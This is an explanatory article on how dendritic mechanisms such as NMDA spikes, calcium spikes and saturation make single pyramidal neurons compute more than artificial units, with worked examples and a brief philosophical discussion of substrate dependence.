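# The computational complexity of single neurons and what it implies about minds in other substrates

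## Neurons, artificial units and the question between them

The computational complexity of a single neuron is the amount of computation needed to turn the signals it receives into the signals it sends. For much of the twentieth century, most theorists treated that amount as small, modelling a neuron as a device that adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. The artificial neural networks behind present-day AI systems are still built from similar units. Meanwhile, neuroscientists studying dendrites, the branches that receive most of a neuron's inputs, found electrical behaviour that simple addition does not capture, and simulations have since quantified the difference. These results also interest philosophers because they may bear on whether a mind could exist in something other than living brain tissue.

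### The parts of a pyramidal neuron

The pyramidal neuron is the main excitatory cell of the cerebral cortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain, and is named for its cone-shaped cell body. Two sets of dendrites grow from the cell body. The basal dendrites spread out nearby, while a single apical dendrite extends towards the surface of the cortex and ends in a tuft of branches. One thin fibre, the axon, carries the cell's output to other neurons.

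A synapse is the junction where the axon of one neuron acts on another neuron, usually on a dendrite. Most types of excitatory neuron receive thousands of synapses, according to a review by Makarov, Pagkalos and Poirazi (2023), *Dendrites and Efficiency*. They add that in the cortex, signals from the senses typically arrive on the basal dendrites, while signals from higher areas more often arrive on the apical dendrite. So a synapse's place on the dendritic tree tends to be related to the kind of information it carries.

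A resting neuron has a membrane voltage of around −70 millivolts, meaning that its inside is negative relative to its outside. When a signal reaches the end of an axon, the axon releases a chemical transmitter, which binds to receptor proteins on the receiving cell and opens channels in its membrane. At an excitatory synapse, positive ions flow in and make the voltage less negative, which is called depolarisation. Current at an inhibitory synapse works against depolarisation. The voltage changes spread along the dendrites to the cell body, shrinking on the way. If enough of them arrive together, the voltage where the axon begins crosses a threshold, sodium channels there open in a chain reaction, and the voltage shoots up and falls back within about a millisecond. This is called a spike, and its size is much the same whether the input barely crossed the threshold or went far past it.

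Idan Segev, John Rinzel and Gordon Shepherd, in their introduction to the biophysicist Wilfrid Rall's *The Theoretical Foundation of Dendritic Function* (1995), estimated that a neuron fires a spike when its cell body is depolarised by 10 to 20 millivolts, and that this requires several tens of excitatory synapses on the dendrites to be active at nearly the same time. Neurons in a living brain receive much more input than that. Beniaguev (2023), in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, simulated a rat pyramidal neuron under conditions meant to resemble those in the living animal. The input was equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses active once a second on average and 2,000 inhibitory synapses active four times a second. The cell received about 16,000 signals a second and fired about one spike a second.

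### Point neurons, perceptrons and artificial units

The oldest mathematical model in this line leaves out nearly all of the above. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, placed every synapse on the cell body, so their neuron has no dendrites. It either fires or stays silent, and it fires when a fixed number of its excitatory synapses are active within a window of less than a quarter of a millisecond. They assumed that this number does not depend on where on the cell the synapses lie. One active inhibitory synapse prevents firing. The only delay is at the synapse, and the wiring never changes.

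Such a neuron behaves like a statement in logic. With two excitatory inputs, A and B, and a threshold of two, it fires only if both are active. With a threshold of one, it fires if either is active. If A is excitatory and B is inhibitory, it computes "A and not B". McCulloch and Pitts showed that nets of these elements can realise any logical expression that meets certain conditions, and they designed one to imitate a sensory illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin only for a moment, but cold if it stays there. They did not claim to have described real tissue. To represent neurons that change with use, they substituted fictitious nets with fixed connections and the same behaviour, and remarked that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation".

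A point neuron is a model that sums all its inputs in one place. Later point neurons also account for the timing of inputs. In the integrate-and-fire model, each input shifts a single voltage by a set amount, the shift fades exponentially, and the model emits a spike and resets when the voltage reaches a threshold. In Beniaguev's version, an excitatory input adds 2 millivolts, of which about 0.74 remain after 20 milliseconds. The effects of two inputs therefore add up only if they arrive close together in time, but where they arrive on the neuron still makes no difference.

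The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt wanted a machine that could learn to recognise patterns. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) described a network with a "retina" of sensory units, a population of association units connected to it largely at random, and a set of response units. An association unit adds its excitatory inputs, subtracts its inhibitory ones, and fires if the result is at or above its threshold. In McCulloch and Pitts's model, by contrast, a single inhibitory input could stop a unit from firing. Learning changes what Rosenblatt called a unit's value, which sets how strongly its impulses affect the units that receive them. Units that were active during a response gain value, so the same stimulus becomes more likely to evoke that response again. Later writers often use "perceptron" for a single unit that sums its inputs and applies a threshold, rather than for the whole network.

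The artificial unit of a present-day network generalises that element. Its formula is

y = f(w·x + b)

where x is a list of input numbers, w a list of weights (one per input), b a number called the bias, and f a fixed nonlinear function. The dot means: multiply each input by its weight and add up the products. A common choice for f is the rectifier, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.

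A unit receives three inputs, x = (1, 0, 1), with weights (0.5, −1, 0.8) and a bias of −1. The weighted sum is 0.5 + 0 + 0.8 = 1.3, and adding the bias leaves 0.3. The rectifier passes positive values unchanged, so the output is 0.3. If the middle input is also 1, its weight of −1 lowers the total to −0.7, and the output is 0. The negative weight corresponds to an inhibitory synapse, and the bias to a threshold with its sign reversed. The formula has no term for an input's position on a dendrite or for when it arrived. Engineers who want a network to handle time have to do so through how they arrange the units and feed in the data.

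### Layers, depth and training

Engineers arrange units in layers, each taking its inputs from the layer before. The layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of units in a layer.

Hidden layers matter because a single unit cannot compute some simple functions. The standard example is "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a unit outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero, and 0 otherwise. To output 0 when both inputs are 0, it needs b to be zero or less. To output 1 when only one input is 1, it needs w₁ + b and w₂ + b both to be positive. Their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, is then also positive, so w₁ + w₂ + b is greater than −b and therefore greater than zero. But w₁ + w₂ + b is the unit's total when both inputs are 1, so any unit that is correct in the other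 three cases wrongly outputs 1 in this one.

One hidden layer of two rectifier units is enough to compute exclusive-or. The first unit computes x₁ + x₂ and the second computes x₁ + x₂ − 1, with negative results set to zero. The output is the first unit's result minus twice the second's. This gives 0 with both inputs off, 1 with one input on, and 2 − 2 = 0 with both on. With more layers, later units can combine the results of earlier ones in more elaborate ways, so researchers can use the depth a network needs for a task as an index of how complicated the task is. The index is rough because the network's width and design also matter.

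Researchers train large networks instead of setting their weights by hand. Training starts from more or less arbitrary weights and uses examples, each an input paired with the output it should produce. The computer runs an example through the network, measures the error, calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose the unit above, which gave 0.3, should have given 0.5. The squared error is 0.04. A small step raises the weights on the two active inputs to 0.54 and 0.84 and the bias to −0.96, and the output becomes 0.42. The weight on the silent input does not change, because it did not contribute to the error. In a network with hidden layers, backpropagation assigns the error to weights further back by applying the chain rule of calculus one layer at a time. Researchers then test the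 trained network on examples not used in training, since a network can fit its own examples and fail on new ones.

The examples can be anything with an input and an output. They can be the signals entering a neuron and the spikes coming out.

### Biophysical models

To collect millions of such examples from a real cell, an experimenter would have to control thousands of synapses at once, so researchers use a biophysical model instead. This is a simulation that divides the neuron into many small pieces and solves equations for the currents in each. The method goes back to Rall.

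Rall's earlier approach treated a dendrite as a leaky electrical cable. He found that a whole branching tree behaves like one unbranched cylinder if, at every fork, the diameters of the daughter branches, each raised to the power 3/2, add up to the parent's diameter raised to the same power. When a branch splits into two equal daughters, each is then 63% as thick as the parent.

In a 1964 paper, Rall gave three reasons for going beyond the cylinder model. Real dendritic trees do not always follow the rule about branch diameters that the model assumes. The model also treats every branch at a given electrical distance from the cell body as doing the same thing, so it cannot describe a burst of input that reaches one branch but not its neighbour. Finally, for problems involving more than two regions with different properties, the exact mathematics was harder to use than a model that divides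 the tree into compartments.

That alternative was to cut the tree into compartments, each small enough to have a single voltage. For compartment i the equation has the form

Cᵢ · dVᵢ/dt = Σⱼ gᵢⱼ(Vⱼ − Vᵢ) + Iᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the compartment's capacitance, the charge needed per unit change in its voltage. The sum adds the currents from neighbouring compartments, each proportional to the voltage difference and to the conductance gᵢⱼ of the link between the two compartments. Iᵢ is the current that enters through the compartment's own membrane, including its synapses. A computer solves all the equations together in small time steps. The compartments can form any branching pattern, and each can have its own inputs. Rall checked a chain of ten compartments against the exact solution for a cylinder and found agreement within 2%.

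He then computed the response at the cell body to the same brief excitatory input at four different places along such a chain. Input next to the cell body produced a peak five times as high as input at the most distant place. The peak also came sooner, after roughly 1 millisecond rather than 3 or 4, assuming the membrane properties of a mammalian spinal motor neuron. Position therefore changed both the size and the timing of the response, even in a dendrite whose membrane was entirely passive, whereas McCulloch and Pitts had assumed that it makes no difference.

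Current biophysical models add the voltage-sensitive channels that experimenters have since found in dendrites. Beniaguev's simulations use a pyramidal neuron model that Hay and colleagues built in 2011 from a reconstructed rat cell. It has 12 ion channels in each dendritic compartment, and running it means solving thousands of coupled nonlinear equations. In Beniaguev's judgement, models like this reproduce nearly all the known electrical behaviour of dendrites, but they are very hard to understand. They are also only as accurate as the measurements behind them, which limits how far a result about the model applies to the living cell.

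### One finding and two readings

Functionalism, one of the two positions in the philosophical dispute, holds that a state is mental because of its causal role, whatever material fills that role. For a functionalist, pain is the state that injury tends to produce and that leads to distress and avoidance, and anything with a state in that role can be in pain.

Substrate dependence is the claim that a mind or an experience requires a particular kind of physical material or mechanism. Someone who holds it could grant that a computer reproduces the behaviour of a brain in every detail and still deny that the computer has a mind.

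In 2021 Beniaguev, Segev and Michael London found that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to reproduce the output of a simulated rat pyramidal neuron at millisecond precision.

The complexity of single neurons can be read as evidence for substrate dependence. A neuron computes far more than an artificial unit, so comparing their numbers overstates how close machines have come to brains. The extra computation comes from the ion channels, receptors and branching shapes of living cells. If a mind depends on computation being done in this way, a system built from simpler parts in another material may lack something a mind requires.

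The other reading attributes the whole result to the simplicity of artificial units. Each unit computes a weighted sum and applies one fixed function, so it takes many of them to imitate a cell with thousands of synapses and a tree of active branches. A network on ordinary computer hardware did reproduce the simulated neuron's output closely. On this view, the finding indicates how many units it takes to match a neuron. The more it takes, the larger a mind built from such units would have to be, but the finding leaves open whether such a mind is possible.

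## How dendrites do more than add up their inputs

To find out whether a dendrite only adds its inputs, neuroscientists activate two inputs separately, then together, and compare the joint response with the sum of the two. If each input alone raises the voltage at the cell body by 2 millivolts and the pair raises it by 4, summation is linear. A joint response of 3 millivolts is sublinear, and one of 7 is superlinear. A dendritic nonlinearity is anything that makes the joint response larger or smaller than the sum. Dendritic effects range from a gradual loss of signal, which leaves addition intact, to large spikes that make a neuron fire several times when addition predicts it will fire once.

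### Losses along the branch

Current that enters at a synapse flows along the inside of the dendrite towards the cell body, and some of it leaks out through the membrane on the way. Rall's cable theory expresses the reach of a voltage as a length constant,

λ = √((d/4) · (Rm/Ra))

where d is the diameter of the branch, Rm the resistance of a unit area of membrane and Ra the resistivity of the fluid inside. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, use 15,000 ohm·cm² for Rm and 150 ohm·cm for Ra. With those values, a branch 1 micrometre thick has a length constant of 500 micrometres. In a very long cable, a steady voltage falls to 37% of its starting value over one length constant, so it keeps about 82% after 100 micrometres and 67% after 200.

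Synaptic inputs lose more than that because they are brief. Part of their current charges the membrane they pass, which lowers and delays the peak. Where a thin branch joins the cell body, the cell body's much larger membrane draws off still more current. These effects alone produced the fivefold difference between near and far inputs in Rall's chain of compartments.

Inputs can still add linearly despite this filtering. If every synapse on a passive dendrite injected a fixed current, the response to two inputs would be exactly the sum of the separate responses. A synapse far from the cell body would then act like one with a smaller weight and a delay, and an engineer could reproduce both in an artificial unit by lowering that input's weight and delivering it later.

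### Saturation among neighbours

Synapses open channels, and the current through an open channel depends on how far the local voltage is from the channel's reversal potential, the voltage at which inward and outward flows balance. For excitatory synapses in the cortex, this is about 0 millivolts. An excitatory input that has already depolarised the branch therefore reduces the current the next one produces.

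A single compartment is enough to show the size of the effect. Suppose that a branch rests at −75 millivolts, that its leak has conductance G, and that its active synapses have a total conductance g. The voltage settles where the current entering through the synapses equals the current leaking out, which gives

depolarisation = 75 · g/(G + g)

One synapse with a conductance of G/20 depolarises the branch by 3.6 millivolts. Ten such synapses on the same branch depolarise it by 25 millivolts, rather than the 36 expected from adding their separate effects. If they sit on ten separate branches, each contributes 3.6 millivolts to its own branch. If no other effects are involved, scattered inputs therefore have more effect than clustered ones. *Cellular computation and cognition* describes a cell with two branches that doesn't fire when several inputs arrive on one branch, but does when the same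 number are divided between both. Such a cell fires only if both branches are active, so it computes "A and B" without special channels in its dendrites.

Filtering and saturation together can limit what a distant part of the tree contributes. Moldwin and Segev (2020), in *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, placed 1,000 excitatory synapses on a biophysical model of a rat pyramidal neuron from layer 5, a deep layer of the cortex. They used the perceptron rule to train it to spike for half of a set of input patterns and stay silent for the rest. Each pattern activated 200 synapses. With 1,000 patterns and all the synapses on the basal dendrites, the model classified every pattern correctly, as did a point neuron. With all the synapses on the apical tuft, it classified 62% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

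Training had strengthened the tuft synapses far beyond the plausible biological range, but this did not solve the problem, because even an enormously strong synapse cannot pull its branch past the reversal potential. When Moldwin and Segev substituted synapses that inject a fixed current, accuracy in the tuft rose to 98.5%. Saturation was therefore the main obstacle, and distance mattered because it put such a low limit on each synapse's influence.

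The basal model had voltage-sensitive channels throughout its dendrites, yet it did no better than a point neuron on this task. A neuron can therefore have complicated dendrites without using them for anything a simpler device could not do.

### The NMDA receptor

Most excitatory synapses in the cortex release the transmitter glutamate, which acts on two main kinds of receptor. AMPA receptors open when glutamate binds and close within a few milliseconds, while NMDA receptors stay active for much longer. In Moldwin and Segev's model, the AMPA current decays with a time constant of 1.7 milliseconds and the NMDA current with a time constant of 43 milliseconds.

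An NMDA receptor needs both glutamate and a depolarised membrane to carry much current. At rest, the negative voltage inside the cell pulls magnesium ions from the surrounding fluid into the channel, where they block almost all current even if the channel is otherwise open. If other synapses depolarise the membrane, the pull weakens and the magnesium ions spend less time in the channel. Sodium and calcium ions then flow in and depolarise the membrane further, which relieves more of the block.

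The neuroscientists Craig Jahr and Charles Stevens described the block with a formula that most biophysical models have adopted in some version. The unblocked fraction at voltage V is

B(V) = 1 / (1 + [Mg] · e^(−γV) / 3.57)

where [Mg] is the concentration of magnesium outside the cell in millimoles per litre and γ sets how steeply the block depends on voltage. With γ = 0.08 per millivolt, the value in Moldwin and Segev's model, and 1 millimole of magnesium, the exponent at −75 millivolts is 0.08 × 75 = 6. Since e⁶ is about 403, and 403/3.57 is 113, the unblocked fraction is 1/114, or about 1%.

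The current depends on this fraction multiplied by the driving force, the distance from 0 millivolts:

| Voltage | Unblocked fraction | Driving force | Current, relative to −75 mV |
|---|---|---|---|
| −75 mV | 1% | 75 mV | 1 |
| −40 mV | 13% | 40 mV | 7.7 |
| −20 mV | 42% | 20 mV | 12.7 |
| 0 mV | 78% | 0 mV | 0 |

Depolarisation from −75 to −20 millivolts removes almost three quarters of the driving force, but the NMDA current still grows about thirteenfold. At an AMPA synapse, the same change would cut the current by almost three quarters. The NMDA figures depend on γ, which sets how steeply the block varies with voltage. With Jahr and Stevens's value of 0.062, the unblocked fractions at −75, −40 and −20 millivolts are about 3%, 23% and 51%, so the switch is less abrupt.

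Growth of this kind can reinforce itself. In the same single compartment, if the AMPA receptors have closed and the NMDA receptors with glutamate bound have a total conductance seven times the leak, the branch can settle at either of two voltages, about −67 or −18 millivolts. A branch that starts below a threshold near −41 millivolts sinks back towards rest. If an earlier input has pushed the branch above that threshold, it climbs to −18 and stays there until the glutamate comes off the receptors, which is called an NMDA spike. In this simple case, the branch has two stable voltages only when the conductance is between about six and nine times the leak. It always sinks back when the conductance is lower and always climbs when it is higher.

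Suppose each of the ten synapses also has an NMDA conductance of 0.7 times the leak, in addition to its AMPA conductance of G/20, which is set low to make up for treating a very brief current as a steady one. If the synapses are scattered over ten branches, each depolarises its own branch by about 4.2 millivolts, and the ten effects add up to 42 at most. If they are all on one branch, they depolarise it by about 61 millivolts. The gap widens when the AMPA receptors close. The scattered branches fall back to within a millivolt of rest, because almost all their NMDA receptors are still blocked, but the shared branch stays 57 millivolts above rest. Clustering was a disadvantage when saturation acted alone, but the NMDA receptors make it an advantage.

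Ten synapses may be too few to trigger an NMDA spike in practice. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* describes a simulated human dendrite with a growing number of active synapses within 20 micrometres. With fewer than ten, AMPA receptors carried most of the current, and an NMDA spike appeared at 19. *Variable Dendritic Integration in Hippocampal CA3 Pyramidal Neurons* reports experiments in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, that activated 20 to 40 synapses to produce NMDA spikes. Faster dendritic spikes, carried by sodium, usually needed only 5 to 20.

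*The properties and implications of NMDA spikes in neocortical pyramidal cells* describes a model of a layer 5 cell in which an NMDA spike required 6 to 8 nanosiemens of NMDA conductance within a 25-micrometre stretch of dendrite, but did not need any other voltage-sensitive current in the dendrite. An inhibitory input on the same dendrite could cancel the spike if it arrived within a window of about 30 milliseconds, while inhibition at the cell body could not. Inhibition on a dendrite can silence one cluster of synapses and leave the others alone, whereas an inhibitory input to a point neuron has the same effect on all the excitatory inputs.

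### Recordings from single branches

The main experimental evidence comes from slices of rat cortex a few tenths of a millimetre thick, which researchers keep alive in a warm salt solution. An experimenter can see an individual branch under the microscope and choose where and when to stimulate it. But slicing cuts many of the cell's connections, so the neuron receives little of the constant input it would have in a living animal. Slice experiments therefore show what a dendrite can do under conditions the experimenter selects, and recordings from living animals have made it less clear whether dendrites do the same in an awake brain.

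In *NMDA spikes in basal dendrites of cortical pyramidal neurons*, Schiller, Major and colleagues (2000) stimulated clusters of neighbouring synapses on basal dendrites. When the inputs were strong enough, the branch produced a local spike that raised the voltage at the cell body by 5.9 millivolts on average and lasted 64 milliseconds at half its height. The spike amplified the response at the cell body by 226%. NMDA receptors carried at least 80% of the charge, and calcium entered only the stimulated stretch of dendrite.

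A neuron needs 10 to 20 millivolts of depolarisation to fire, and one such dendritic spike supplies between a third and over half of that. It also lasts much longer than a spike in the axon, so a second branch has tens of milliseconds to add its own contribution.

Other cells show the same dependence on NMDA receptors. *NMDA spikes mediate amplification of inputs in the rat piriform cortex* reports that in slices of this region, which processes smell, the slow spikes kept about 91% of their height after a toxin blocked the sodium channels. The difference, measured in five cells, was small enough to be chance.

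Alon Polsky, Bartlett Mel and Jackie Schiller (2004) then investigated how far this cooperation between synapses extends. They filled layer 5 cells from young rats with a fluorescent dye and placed two stimulating electrodes close to a thin branch. They activated each electrode alone and then both together, usually with two pulses 20 milliseconds apart, and recorded the voltage at the cell body. To check which synapses they had activated, they watched for calcium entering the dendrite near each electrode.

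When the electrodes were 20 to 40 micrometres apart on one branch, the way their inputs combined depended on input strength. Weak inputs added linearly. Once the response at the cell body passed an average of 3.3 millivolts, the combined response jumped to roughly 2.6 times the sum of the separate ones. Still stronger inputs summed sublinearly, usually because one electrode alone already triggered a local spike and the other added little. The actual response plotted against the expected sum forms an S-shaped curve.

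In 14 experiments on 13 cells, inputs on different branches simply added over most of the range, and only very large inputs gave slightly more than the sum. This difference between inputs on the same branch and inputs on different branches is hard to explain if the neuron adds up all its inputs and then applies a single nonlinear function, as an artificial unit does, because the same two responses should then combine in the same way wherever they come from.

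Polsky, Mel and Schiller also measured the limits of the effect:

- **Distance.** Inputs less than 40 micrometres apart on one unbranched stretch interacted strongly. Between 45 and 80 micrometres the interaction was weak, with a response about 1.3 times the sum, and beyond that the inputs just added. A fork between the two electrodes had much the same effect as a long distance.
- **Time.** The second input could follow the first by up to 40 milliseconds, though the boost shrank noticeably after 15 to 25.
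- **Receptors.** Drugs that block NMDA receptors abolished the superlinear response in seven of ten neurons and reduced it by about 80% in the other three, where sodium channels may have supplied the rest.

The experiments used only inputs too weak to make the cell fire, at no more than two sites at a time. The review *Anatomy and physiology of the thick-tufted layer 5 pyramidal neuron* still treats the findings as support for an older theoretical proposal that each thin branch acts as its own small summing unit.

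There is some disagreement about what triggers these spikes. *Extrasynaptic Glutamate Receptor Activation as Cellular Bases for Dynamic Range Compression* points out that experimenters generally have to stimulate the synapses more than once to get an NMDA spike. It proposes that repeated stimulation makes glia, the supporting cells around neurons, release glutamate instead of removing it, and that this glutamate also activates receptors outside the synapses. On this account, depolarisation by neighbouring synapses is not enough to trigger a spike.

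The repeated pulses have another possible explanation. Glutamate from the first pulse is still bound to the NMDA receptors when the second arrives, so more of them are ready to conduct. Polsky, Mel and Schiller did get superlinear responses from single pulses, but with a higher threshold (5.3 millivolts instead of 3.3) and a smaller boost. The dispute affects estimates of how often NMDA spikes occur naturally, since ordinary activity might release less glutamate than a strong artificial stimulus. It does not affect the finding that NMDA receptors make neighbouring inputs add superlinearly in a slice.

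### The order of inputs

A dendrite's response can also depend on the order in which its synapses are activated. As in Rall's chain of compartments, a far input reaches its peak at the cell body a few milliseconds later than a near one. If the far input comes first, the two peaks arrive close together and add up to a larger one, whereas a near input that comes first has begun to fade before the far one peaks. A passive dendrite therefore responds more strongly to sequences that run from the tip of the branch towards the cell body, as *Dendritic heterosynaptic plasticity arises from calcium-based input learning* also notes.

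Branco, Clark and Häusser (2010), in *Dendritic Discrimination of Temporal Input Sequences in Cortical Neurons*, tested whether single dendrites of pyramidal neurons in rat brain slices respond differently when the same inputs arrive in a different order. They bathed the tissue in glutamate locked inside an inactive molecule, then used a laser to release it at one dendritic spine after another. Spines are the small protrusions on which most excitatory synapses sit, so this let them control the position and timing of every input. They activated the same 8 to 10 spines along a branch at the same intervals, moving towards the cell body in some trials and away from it in others.

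The inward order produced a response at the cell body 31% larger than the outward order did. The difference was greatest when the sequence moved along the branch at 2.6 micrometres per millisecond. At that speed it covers 100 micrometres in just under 40 milliseconds, about the interval over which Polsky, Mel and Schiller saw inputs cooperate.

Branco and colleagues attributed the effect to NMDA receptors combined with a gradient of impedance along the branch. Impedance, the change in local voltage for a given current, is high at the thin, closed tip and low near the cell body, where current drains away easily. An input at the tip therefore produces a large local depolarisation and unblocks many NMDA receptors, which strengthens the response to the inputs that follow closer to the cell body. A sequence that starts near the cell body begins with small depolarisations that unblock few receptors.

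The same gradient changes how inputs combine along a single branch. Branco and Häusser (2011), in *Synaptic integration gradients in single cortical pyramidal cell dendrites*, found that inputs near the cell body add almost linearly, while inputs closer to the tip boost each other more. A synapse's position therefore determines how it combines with its neighbours, as well as the size and timing of its own effect.

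These results don't show that neurons recognise sequences in ordinary life. The experimenters chose the order and speed of the inputs, and a 31% difference in subthreshold voltage changes the output only if the cell is already close to firing. But an artificial unit produces the same output whatever order its inputs arrive in.

### Calcium spikes and the apical dendrite

The strongest of these mechanisms involves the long apical dendrite of layer 5 cells. Its tuft can lie more than half a millimetre away from the cell body, and signals that start there mostly fade before they reach the cell body. Large spikes can also start near the base of the tuft, where the dendrite has many voltage-sensitive calcium channels. These channels open only after a strong depolarisation, but they then produce a broad spike that can travel to the cell body and make the neuron fire several times in quick succession.

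Input from the tuft alone seldom reaches the threshold for a calcium spike. Matthew Larkum, Julius Zhu and Bert Sakmann (1999) found that a spike at the cell body makes this threshold much easier to reach. They recorded simultaneously from the cell body and apical dendrite of individual layer 5 neurons in slices of rat cortex. Through the dendritic electrode they injected a current shaped like a synaptic input. On its own, this current was too weak to cause a calcium spike, and very little of it reached the cell body. A short pulse at the cell body alone produced a single ordinary spike. When the two occurred within several milliseconds of each other, the dendrite produced a calcium spike and the cell fired a burst.

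An input that causes no spikes and an input that causes one can together cause a burst, rather than the single spike expected from simple addition. This happens because an axonal spike travels back up the apical dendrite as well as down the axon. It is still large enough when it reaches the calcium zone to bring the zone nearer its threshold. If tuft input is depolarising the zone at that moment, the calcium channels open, and the resulting calcium spike causes the burst. Larkum, Zhu and Sakmann also found that an inhibitory input to the distal dendrite could prevent the calcium spike, and therefore the burst, while the cell still fired its single spike.

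Because the experimenters injected current directly, their recordings do not show how real synapses on the thin branches of the tuft could provide enough drive. *Synaptic integration in tuft dendrites of layer 5 pyramidal neurons* (2009) reports that the thinnest tuft branches could not start calcium spikes but did produce NMDA spikes. Recordings and simulations both indicated that these NMDA spikes were the main way distant input made the neuron fire. Clusters of synapses in the tuft can thus set off NMDA spikes, whose current spreads to the calcium zone, which in turn acts on the cell body.

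Calcium channels also allow some dendrites in the human cortex to produce a calcium spike in response to either of two inputs but not to both. This is the exclusive-or function, which a single artificial unit cannot compute.

A burst could mark when sensory signals on the basal dendrites agree with signals from higher areas on the apical dendrite. Makarov and colleagues describe spikes of this kind as the way a single cell combines the two streams, and some researchers have proposed that they also play a part in conscious perception.

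## The single neuron as a two-layer network

Dendritic nonlinearities add to a neuron's abilities only if they let it compute something a point neuron cannot. The usual test is whether the neuron can compute a function that no single threshold unit can, the best-known being exclusive-or.

### Linear separability

Suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when their weighted sum passes a threshold. The four possible input pairs are the corners of a square. The equation w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b = 0 describes a straight line, and the unit outputs 1 for corners on one side and 0 for corners on the other. With a thousand inputs, the line becomes a hyperplane, a flat boundary in thousand-dimensional space. Moldwin and Segev describe what a perceptron learns as a boundary of this kind, separating two groups of patterns.

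A function is linearly separable if a flat boundary can separate all the inputs that should give 1 from all those that should give 0. "A or B" and "A and B" are both separable, since one line can cut (0, 0) off from the other three points and another can cut off (1, 1). Exclusive-or is not separable, so a single unit cannot compute it. A line would have to put (1, 0) and (0, 1) on one side and (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the other, but both pairs have the same midpoint, (½, ½), which cannot lie on both sides.

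Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a proof of this limit in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. According to Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons*, many computer scientists blamed it for a slump in neural network research that lasted until the 1980s.

A threshold unit can't compute some other functions for the same reason. Suppose a neuron has four inputs that signal red, green, circle and square, and it should fire for a red circle or a green square but not for a red square or a green circle. To fire for the first two, a threshold unit would need the weights for red and circle to sum to more than the threshold, and likewise those for green and square, so the four weights would total more than twice the threshold. But to stay silent for the other two, it would need red plus square and green plus circle each to sum to no more than the threshold, so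 the same four weights would total at most twice the threshold.

### Branches as hidden units

A neuron with nonlinear branches can solve the colour and shape problem with excitatory synapses alone. Suppose the red and circle inputs are next to each other on one branch, and the green and square inputs are next to each other on another. Suppose also that a branch produces an NMDA spike only when both of its inputs are active, and that the cell is close enough to threshold for one such spike to make it fire. A red circle then triggers a spike on the first branch, and a green square triggers one on the second. A red square activates only one input on each branch, so neither branch spikes.

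The neuroscientists Bartlett Mel and Panayiota Poirazi turned this idea into a general model, in which a neuron is a small network with one hidden layer:

y = g( Σⱼ aⱼ · s( Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ ) )

Here xᵢ is the activity of input i and wᵢⱼ is the strength of its synapse on branch j. Each branch adds up its own inputs and passes the total through an S-shaped function s. The number aⱼ sets how strongly branch j affects the cell body, which adds up the branches and converts the result into a firing rate through a second function, g. If s were a straight line, the expression would reduce to a single weighted sum passed through g, and the cell would be a point neuron.

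For example, let s(u) = u⁴/(u⁴ + 81), which stays nearly flat for weak input, reaches half its maximum at u = 3 and levels off at 1. Four active synapses of weight 1 on one branch give s(4) = 256/337, or about 0.76. The same four synapses spread over four branches give 4 × s(1) = 4/82, or about 0.05. A point neuron receives a total input of 4 in both cases.

A neuron with nonlinear branches still cannot compute exclusive-or if all its synapses are excitatory and s and g never decrease. Switching on another input can never lower the output of such a neuron, but in exclusive-or the second input has to switch the output off. Inhibition makes this possible. Let x₁ excite branch 1 with weight 1 and inhibit branch 2 with weight −1, and let x₂ do the reverse. If a branch responds only when its sum exceeds ½, one input alone activates one branch, and two inputs together cancel on both. The neuron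 computes exclusive-or if its cell body fires when either branch responds. The axon of a cortical neuron generally either excites its targets or inhibits them, so x₂, which excites branch 2, would have to inhibit branch 1 through an intermediate inhibitory cell. Poirazi told Quanta Magazine that she already knew two dendrites together could compute exclusive-or.

Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Mel tested the two-layer model in *Pyramidal Neuron as Two-Layer Neural Network* (2003). They simulated a pyramidal cell from the hippocampus in biophysical detail, activated dozens of synapses in varying arrangements on its apical dendrites, and found that the two-layer formula could predict how fast the simulated cell fired. The hidden units corresponded to the cell's long, thin end branches. Makarov, Poirazi and colleagues summarise the result as showing that an artificial network needs at least two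 layers to predict the cell's behaviour. Because the study used a simulated cell, it supports the two-layer description of real neurons only as far as the simulation is accurate.

The formula also uses average input rates to predict an average firing rate, and it has no term for time. It gives the same answer for an input pattern that makes a cell fire ten evenly spaced spikes in a second as for one that makes it fire ten spikes in two tight bursts. Beniaguev, Segev and London needed a network of five to eight layers to match individual spikes to the millisecond.

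Branches also don't correspond to hidden units as neatly as the formula implies. The formula gives each branch a single function s, but Branco and Häusser found that inputs near the tip of a branch boost each other more than inputs near the cell body do. Makarov and colleagues also cite modelling by Willem Wybo and colleagues in which pyramidal neurons had substantially fewer functional subunits than branches. In that work the number and extent of the subunits could change with inhibition and the balance of inputs, so the same cell might act as a wider or narrower hidden layer at different times.

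### Calcium spikes in human dendrites

A dendrite whose response fell as its input grew could compute exclusive-or without inhibition. *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues, 2020) reports such a response in pyramidal neurons from layers 2 and 3, upper layers of the cortex that are disproportionately thick in humans. Surgeons had removed the tissue from outside the seizure focus in 27 patients with epilepsy and from outside the tumour in 3 patients with brain tumours. The researchers kept slices of it alive, placed one electrode on the cell body and another on the apical dendrite, and recorded from 52 dendrites.

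In these cells, a steady voltage in the dendrite fell to 37% of its size over 195 micrometres on the way to the cell body. The cell bodies lay about 850 micrometres below the cortical surface on average, so if the loss continues at that rate, a signal from the top of the dendrite reaches the cell body at about 1% of its original size.

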